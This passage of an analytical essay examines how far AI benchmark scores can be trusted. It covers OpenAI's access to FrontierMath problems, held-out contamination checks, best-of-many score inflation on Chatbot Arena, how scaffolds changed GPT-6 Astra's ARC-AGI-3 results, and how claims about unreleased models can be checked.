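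In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on data that resembles the test. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on varying proportions of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site. The copy fine-tuned without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons, while the copy fine-tuned on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve, so the training had prepared the model for one kind of test without making it more capable in general.

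Gains like this make "can" harder to interpret, because enough training will teach a model things it could not do before. Counting the training toward the budget B helps, since a model that needs fifty examples to do a task is closer to having the ability than one that needs a million. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) tries to measure that distance. An algorithm tunes a string of numerical vectors, called a soft prompt, and places it before the question, while the model's weights stay fixed. The more vectors a model needs, the less accessible the ability. Repeating a single token took few vectors, while chess kept improving with hundreds. The experiments were small, and on most tasks the scores were still improving when training stopped. A soft prompt alone also partly reversed a fine-tune, which suggests that some fine-tuning changes what a model readily does more than what it is able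 to do.

If one developer has trained on problems like those in a test and another has not, the ranking of their models partly reflects that difference in training. One remedy is to train every model on the task before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without a separate set of training examples. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems, agreed much more closely after the extra training. The researchers also checked the method on held-out questions, in case the models were merely fitting the test. Outside researchers can use the method only on models they can train.

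### Who owned FrontierMath

All these methods prepare a model for a kind of task, but someone who has the questions can prepare it for the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished maths problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and a program can check each answer, which is often a whole number. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day, in a footnote to a revised version of Epoch's paper.

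Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms a month later. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finishing. For that set, OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

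Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch says it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, asked for it before the November launch, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. But it acknowledges that nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it did not do so systematically.

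Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. OpenAI would have had little time to use them, since Epoch seems to have begun collecting the problems only around September 2024. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on held-out problems.

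The critics' main objection was that nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise. A written contract would have given Epoch a legal claim if a breach came to light, but detecting a breach would still have required access to OpenAI's training data and logs. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, and whether it had used the material to generate more training data.

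A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that OpenAI could have used the problems to validate a program that grades reasoning steps, then used that program to train o3. A developer can also score several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best. In both cases, the developer uses the test to build the model without putting the problems in the training data. If McAleese's statement is true, OpenAI did neither.

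### The disputed scores

Epoch's own measurements came out much lower than OpenAI's:

| Model | OpenAI's result | Epoch's result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% (prerelease version, December 2024) | about 10% (released version, April 2025) |
| o3-mini, high effort | over 32% (January 2025) | 11% |

The o3 comparison that Crouse (2025) describes in *OpenAI's o3* involves two different models, and the released one was smaller. The o3-mini comparison is cleaner because OpenAI published its figure on the day it released the model. OpenAI (2025) specified that o3-mini had used a Python tool and solved the problems on the first attempt, and called the numbers provisional.

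Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations for the gaps. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, used more computation, or tested on a different subset (the 180 problems in a November 2024 version instead of the 290 in Epoch's).

The third explanation, the choice of problems, may have contributed, but it cannot by itself account for the gap in either model's scores unless the problems themselves changed between versions. In Epoch's test, o3-mini solved about 32 of 290 problems, or 11 per cent. Suppose that all 32 were among OpenAI's 180. Suppose also that the 180 included the ten problems Epoch later made public and left out of its own test, and that o3-mini solved all ten. Its score would then be 42 out of 180, or 23 per cent, well short of OpenAI's 32 per cent. The same calculation for o3 gives at most about 22 per cent, against the 25.2 per cent that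 OpenAI announced.

There is better evidence that extra computation helps explain OpenAI's high score with o3-mini. Glazer saw the reasoning records from that run and described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and starting again. He was fairly sure that no public setting could produce that level of performance. Epoch's test allowed only 100,000 tokens per problem until November 2025, when Epoch raised the limit tenfold because models kept running out.

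OpenAI's and Epoch's results also differ by difficulty. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, notes that OpenAI reported 28 per cent on the third and hardest tier, close to its overall score of 32 per cent. Epoch, testing o3-mini at medium effort, found a much higher success rate on the first tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning could explain OpenAI's more even results if it helps most on hard problems. Prior exposure to the answers could also explain them, because hard problems are not much harder than easy ones for a model that has seen the answers.

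Epoch could settle part of this without OpenAI's help. It could recalculate its existing results on the 180 problems without new runs, then vary the token limit with its own scaffold, as far as the public interface allows. To isolate the effect of the scaffold, Epoch would need OpenAI's software, or OpenAI would need to run the model on Epoch's software. A list of the problems o3-mini solved in January 2025 would help assess all three explanations, but only OpenAI can supply one for the whole run.

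Choosing the luckiest of several versions has too small an effect to explain the 15-point o3 gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would score about 5 points too high on average. Using the benchmark to guide months of development could have had a larger effect, because it would have produced real improvement on problems of that type.

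### Results on held-out problems

A held-out test uses questions or answers that the developer has never had. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on held-out ones, the developer has probably used them. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later, is research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see before the benchmark's 2026 revision. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problem statements and 237 of the solutions. On Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

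Epoch AI has published separate results for several of OpenAI's later models, including GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*).

| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch withheld them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
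| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of over-fitting. That is reasonable, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access. Models from other developers would provide a control. If a Claude model, whose developer has seen neither set, also does about 30 points better on the held-out problems, the difference comes from the problems.

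On Tiers 1–3, the difference is in the opposite direction. Epoch notes that it is not statistically significant, but with only 53 withheld solutions, the test has little statistical power. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 7.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* (January 2025), the economist Romer argued that withholding the solutions was no safeguard, because OpenAI had the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He compared this to a rich pupil getting the exam paper early and hiring tutors. The objection applies to Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has every statement, but not to the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld entirely, at least until Epoch first sent them through OpenAI's interface to run a test.

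Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch did test the released o3, but not the version reported to have scored 25.2 per cent. The held-out results are for models released much later, so they do not confirm the original claim.

A lab can score high without owning the problems. By 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's Tier 4, with both running on Epoch's standard scaffold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

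### Errors in the secret problems

Keeping a test secret prevents models from being trained on it, but also means fewer people can notice its mistakes. The essay on over-updating reports that its author needed five minutes to see that a published sample problem made no sense as printed. The sample had been public for four months, apparently without anyone telling Epoch about the mistake, and far fewer people had read the private problems.

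In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

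The errors cast doubt on an earlier claim about what models could not do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had pooled more than a hundred runs by various models and estimated that the share of problems solved by at least one run would level off below 70 per cent. Errors in the answer key may account for part of that limit, because a correct solution counted as a failure wherever the official answer was wrong.

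The faulty answers could also be used to test for contamination. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the old key has either made the author's mistake independently or learned from the key. Epoch could look for such matches in its stored runs and compare OpenAI's models with those of companies that never had the solutions.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. If that figure includes the held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them, and memorised answers cannot explain the result. If OpenAI ran the test only on the problems it can see, the score does not rule out memorisation.

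Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 with no known solution as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned the answers. As people or models publish solutions, Epoch can drop the problems whose solutions a newer model might have trained on and compare models on the rest. This protects against training on answers without anyone having to keep the questions secret.

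### Reporting the best of several results

Keeping a test secret does not remove the upward bias from reporting the best of many noisy scores. A score near 76 per cent on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 100), or about 4.3 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. A developer that tests ten equally good variants and publishes the top score will therefore overstate that variant's true score by about 6.6 points on average.

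The overstatement is smaller when the variants are similar and answer the same questions, because they share some of their luck. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, it falls from 6.6 points to about 4.6. An outsider who sees one published score cannot correct for this without knowing the number of variants and the correlation.

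Singh and colleagues found that some developers could enter several variants of a model under anonymous names on Chatbot Arena, which scores models from visitors' votes, and then publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. The highest score among 27 equally good variants would, on average, be about two standard errors too high.

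The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies ended 17 points apart, a lead that corresponds to winning about 52 per cent of votes. The difference was pure noise, but a developer could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. This gave them an interest in the outcome and the access to run this experiment.

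Private testing also gives a developer data. The study estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent. The extra data may matter more than lucky selection, since training on Arena data more than doubled the small model's win rate on Arena-style prompts. A fresh round of votes would remove the luck but not the effect of the training.

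The site's operators rejected much of this. Ion Stoica, a co-founder, said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators said they had published their policy on prerelease testing in March 2024, that any developer could submit more models, and that developers were not treated unfairly if others chose to test more often. They also saw no sense in displaying scores for models the public could not use. Letting every developer submit more models is a weak answer to the statistical objection, because the best of 27 variants' scores is biased upwards whoever enters them. Publishing the number of variants would let readers allow for the bias without revealing anything about the unreleased models.

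The operators had already revised their policy in April 2025, a few weeks before the study appeared, to require fair and reproducible evaluations. Meta had taken second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The operators said that Meta had misread the earlier policy. After the study, they agreed to change how the site chooses which models to show voters, which affects how much data each developer receives, but they declined to limit the number of private variants.

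## Scaffolds supplied by the developer or by the tester

It is still unknown how much OpenAI's scaffold added to o3-mini's FrontierMath score. ARC-AGI-3 allows a cleaner comparison, because testers have run the same models on it with several scaffolds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at best with one scaffold and 99.9 per cent with another.

### What a scaffold does in a long task

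A language model retains nothing between requests. If a game takes 200 moves, the scaffold makes at least 200 requests, and each must supply whatever the model needs to know about the earlier moves. One move goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold converts the current screen into text and adds it to the history.
2. It sends the history to the model, which writes private reasoning and then a visible reply.
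3. It looks for a valid move in the reply and asks again if there is none.
4. It makes the move in the game. If the model has tools, it may first run code that the model has written.
5. It assembles the next request from some or all of what has happened so far.

The fifth step causes much of the trouble. If the scaffold leaves out the private reasoning, the history shows the model's moves but not the reasons for them. The history also eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A scaffold can then delete the oldest part (truncation), replace it with a summary (compaction), or keep the full record outside the window. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a scaffold that logs every observation, action and outcome, and the model searches the log by writing code. This still worked with logs of more than 100,000 lines.

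Anyone can build a scaffold, but a developer can tune one with information that outsiders lack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show customers their models' raw reasoning, but their own engineers can read it to find where a model lost track of a task, or compare a summary with the reasoning it replaced. A developer can also train the model and the scaffold to work together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models on conversations that keep earlier reasoning and are summarised when they get long. A model trained this way may do badly in a scaffold that discards earlier reasoning and doesn't summarise.

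### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on it, describes the screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned earlier. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 that ARC Prize reserves for its competition.

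The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level scores (h/a)², with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count, where a completed level scores 4 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. A model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as the person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

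Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning, running code and trying out moves in a simulation cost money but do not lower the score.

A score of 100 per cent is well above a typical person's score. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the upper-median performance among those who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one.

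When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 per cent, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, and took nearly four times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.5 per cent.

### What the low scores measured

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks for the causes of the models' low scores, 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, in the models themselves. Staff used AI tools to analyse 160 replays and reasoning records, and checked the findings by hand. They concluded that Opus 4.7 settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 never settled on one. In one game, GPT-5.5 named the right mechanism but kept returning to the idea that it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 had not returned its reasoning in the normal test,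 so ARC Prize studied a separate run with a setup that drew out more explicit descriptions of what the model was doing.

In July 2026 OpenAI found another cause when it examined attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell that limit holds about 42 screens. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level that takes about 50 actions, so even if a model played at human pace, the scaffold would delete the start of the level before the model finished it.

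OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. GPT-5.5 had failed to settle on a theory, as one would expect of a model that loses its reasoning after every move. But OpenAI published no new score for GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how much of that failure came from the scaffold. Sol's higher score was still below the estimated human average.

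The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this result with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Claude's from the semi-private ones. With ARC Prize's scaffold, Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games but only 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two scaffolds. The one it calls the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, with no tools, and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these are the two settings that OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort:

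| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
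| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The usual comparison, 62.7 against 99.9 per cent, is between the standard scaffold at maximum effort and the adapter at high effort. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 80 points. Astra scored higher using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than using the standard scaffold at maximum effort. Effort made little difference with the adapter, partly because scores were already so close to 100 per cent.

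The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

In the standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. Without private reasoning, the model may work things out in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. At low effort, it may move that work into its private reasoning, which the scaffold discards. Some of the difference may also be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test once.

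OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra's 99.9 per cent alongside 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's own scaffold. The other two models used ARC Prize's standard one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, points out that the fair comparison is 62.7 for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, and admits that TNW had repeated the unfair one. TNW also reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort. The 99.9 in the final version is the best of six scores.

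The choice of scaffold also affects which model comes first. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these figures from December, apart from Claude's adapter score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Standard | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points with the standard scaffold, while Astra leads by 2 with the adapters. The *Results* table lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without the scaffold used, although ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it will label the scaffold. So GPT-5.6's 7.78 per cent and GPT-6's 99.95 appear in the same column, as if they came from the same test. I've inferred that Claude's 97.7 is an adapter score because it is so far above Claude's score with the standard scaffold.

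### The $10,000 limit

Each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize allows per run on semi-private tasks. The cheapest cost $17,332, and together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices. The testing policy contains no exception for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize still states in its leaderboard notes that the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

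The April paper on ARC-AGI-3 sets a cutoff at five times the human action count because a full evaluation of a frontier model would cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize no longer follows this written limit when it tests leading commercial models. It was more careful with o3. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet distinguished the run within that test's limit from the more expensive one.

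The limit still appears in the rules for outsiders who want ARC Prize to verify their own systems. They may spend at most $10,000 on running the system, and their code must be open source and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize chooses which entries to verify and reimburses up to $2,500. Commercial models qualify by a different route, which normally requires the developer to earn more than $10 million a month from its API. ARC Prize reasons that a large customer base discourages a developer from tuning a model to one benchmark.

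### What outsiders can inspect

Nearly all of the test software is public. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how to download the code, choose a model and run it on the available games. The user needs a key from ARC Prize and an account with the model's developer. Replays show every move in ARC Prize's own runs. Any paying customer can switch on the two documented settings behind Astra's higher score, so an outsider can repeat the adapter test on the 25 public games. At high effort, that would cost about $8,600 if the price per game were the same as on the semi-private set.

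Customers cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI preserves between moves. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, explains that a customer can leave the conversation on OpenAI's servers or store an encrypted copy and send it back with the next request. Compaction produces another encrypted item, which the customer can also store and return. The customer cannot read either item or pass it to another company's model. Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning too. Mozilla.ai sells an alternative to these arrangements, but its technical description agrees with ARC Prize's, which calls the preserved state opaque.

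An outsider can therefore measure how much the preserved state helps without learning why it helps. An outsider could run the public games with each setting alone to separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of compaction, which OpenAI's published scores combine. But the outsider can't check whether a summary left out a crucial rule, or find out how well Claude would play with Astra's notes. Even the standard scaffold controls only the tester's side of the exchange. ARC Prize acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools behind the developer's interface, where ARC Prize can't see them.

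### Why ARC Prize reports both scores

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they measure different things. The standard score shows how models compare when each gets the same minimal interface and must choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

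This was a change from April, when the benchmark's creators said that the official leaderboard would not use a harness. After OpenAI's post in July, Chollet told critics that scaffolds made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

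Using the same scaffold for every model can also make comparisons unfair. The Decoder reports that part of the argument in July was about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 16 points lower with the standard scaffold than with the adapter, while Gemini 4 Argon scored about 48 points lower. A low score with the standard scaffold may mean that a model is poor at learning new games, or only that its developer trained it to rely on reasoning that the scaffold discards.

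The adapter score is the relevant one for claims about what a model can do, because a single successful configuration is enough to support them. OpenAI's advantage was mainly that it knew which settings mattered, and outsiders could use those settings too once OpenAI had published them.

### Scaffolds built by outsiders

Some outsiders had already done better than OpenAI. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems that researchers and hobbyists built around existing models. These are some of the entries for the public ARC-AGI-3 games:

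| Entry | Date (2026) | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | 4 May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw, adapted by ARC Prize | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100% | $2,986 |

Tycho's entry has the same date as OpenAI's post announcing 38.3 per cent on the same 25 games. The most expensive system in the table did far worse than the cheapest, although the entries do not all use the same model. The OpenClaw entry had memory and could run code, but these tools alone were not enough either.

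The three July systems all test their ideas before acting on them. Baseline1 has the model write a Python program that simulates the game, checks the program, and then uses it to plan. Retrodict makes the model show that a proposed rule would have reproduced everything in the log before it makes another move. Tycho can have a second agent build a simulation. Testing ideas first suits the scoring system very well, because only mistakes made in the game count against the score.

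Schema is the best scaffold to compare with OpenAI's because its builders used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of 95.35 per cent on the public games. The model had scored 13.3 per cent with ARC Prize's scaffold and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. The Schema score is somewhat inflated, because the builders took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better score. Schema also let the model write and run programs, which OpenAI's test did not. Still, the 57-point gap between the Schema and OpenAI results is too large to be explained by luck in the reruns alone.

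Companies with much larger resources also build scaffolds for other developers' models. NVIDIA reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 per cent.

Community scores need more caution than ARC Prize's own because the builders report them, ARC Prize does not verify them by default, and the builders could study the games in advance. ARC Prize's documents disagree about how hard those games are. The benchmark paper describes the public set as materially easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3 and 7.8 per cent fit the paper's description. If that description is right, a perfect public score may well overstate how a system would do on hidden games.

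### Whose intelligence the score measures

*ARC-AGI-3* raises a deeper objection to these scaffolds. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, and a scaffold can contain a good deal of its engineers' preparation. The paper's extreme case is its own released software, which replays human solutions and reportedly scores 100 per cent on every public game. The objection also covers subtler help, such as an engineer's choice of which tools to provide.

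Their main evidence comes from researchers whom ARC Prize hired to build scaffolds around three public games. ARC Prize then tried the scaffolds on public games that the researchers had not seen. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the scaffold. The authors conclude that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The 97.1 per cent score showed that the model could read the screen and play well, so its zero without the scaffold was a poor guide to what it could do.

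OpenAI replies that nobody uses a model without a scaffold, so a test should use the scaffold that customers get. This is a persuasive defence of the adapter, which contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3 and which ARC Prize now accepts. It is a weaker defence of a system like baseline1, whose method happens to suit games with fixed rules and free simulation, so a business that wants to automate invoices learns little from its results.

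The engineers' contribution is also hard to separate from the model's. When ARC Prize ran Astra in the PRO-LONG scaffold, the engineers had supplied a log and a place to run code, and the model wrote its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers had no such help.

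Hidden games can test whether outsiders' methods generalise. In ARC Prize's open competition, entrants submit complete systems that run offline on games they have never seen. At the end of June, the leading entry came from a group called Tufa Labs. ARC Prize describes it as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent. The same group had won a 2025 preview competition, which had far fewer games, with 12.58 per cent. So software designed by outsiders can do well on unfamiliar games, although the contest doesn't show how much of the score came from the scaffold and how much from training the model.

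The same test would work for Tycho. At its public cost per game, a run on the 55 semi-private games would cost about $6,600, within the limit for outside entries. Under the policy, ARC Prize would accept a perfect public score as confirmed if the semi-private score came within 15 points of it.

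## Unreleased models and what can be checked without running them

After OpenAI published the settings behind GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3, any paying customer could use them. Outsiders cannot do that with an unreleased model, and some of the most striking capability claims of 2026 concern such models. They can still examine what the model produced. They can learn a great deal from a mathematical proof, but less from a list of software flaws.

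### How far ahead the internal models are

The gap between internal and public models is easiest to express as the time from when a developer first has a model at a given level of ability to when the public can use one. Outsiders see only the end of this period. But when a developer announces a result from an unreleased model, the period must already have begun, so the time from announcement to release is a minimum for the gap. For o3 that time was 117 days, and the public waited even longer for the ability OpenAI had announced, because the released version was weaker.

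The evidence from 2026 shows a gap between internal and public models, but not how long it is. OpenAI's post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) credits a major proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Customers were already using Astra, while OpenAI had been training the internal model since 28 August and had not finished. The post gives no release date for the internal model and no benchmark score that would allow a comparison with public models.

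Epoch AI has measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models available to the public. Since January 2026 it has averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If internal models improve at the same rate of 2 points a month, one that is three months from release would be about 6 points ahead of the public frontier. An outsider whose experiment needs a model's weights faces both gaps, because open-weight models trail the public frontier, which itself trails the internal one. A combined lag of several months is a reasonable guess, but the only firm minimum, from o3, predates 2026.

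Some models are released only to selected organisations. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. Those organisations can see what the model does with their code, while everyone else depends on what Anthropic and its partners publish.

### Models that change or disappear

Once a developer changes or withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer reproduce its results, and even the developer may struggle to do so. During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. To rerun the effort faithfully, OpenAI would need both versions and a record of when each agent switched. Open-weight models are the exception, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

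Developers eventually withdraw their older models, which also limits what outsiders can learn from a new discovery. If an internal model finds a proof first, a fair test of whether a public model could have found it requires an older model with no internet access, because any model trained after publication may have had the proof in its training data.

### Three results that anyone can check

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+δ) for any δ > 0 once n is large enough. One can disprove this by finding a single δ for which arrangements of arbitrarily many points have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts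 the boundary of automated reasoning*.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, and it accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that, without an outside force, smooth flows stay smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down under some smooth force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up until the velocity grows without bound in a finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

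OpenAI published this proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a proof assistant. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Anyone can rerun that check on their own computer. OpenAI's own model, GPT-6 Astra, produced and verified the Lean version in 17 hours. This doesn't affect the check, because the program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

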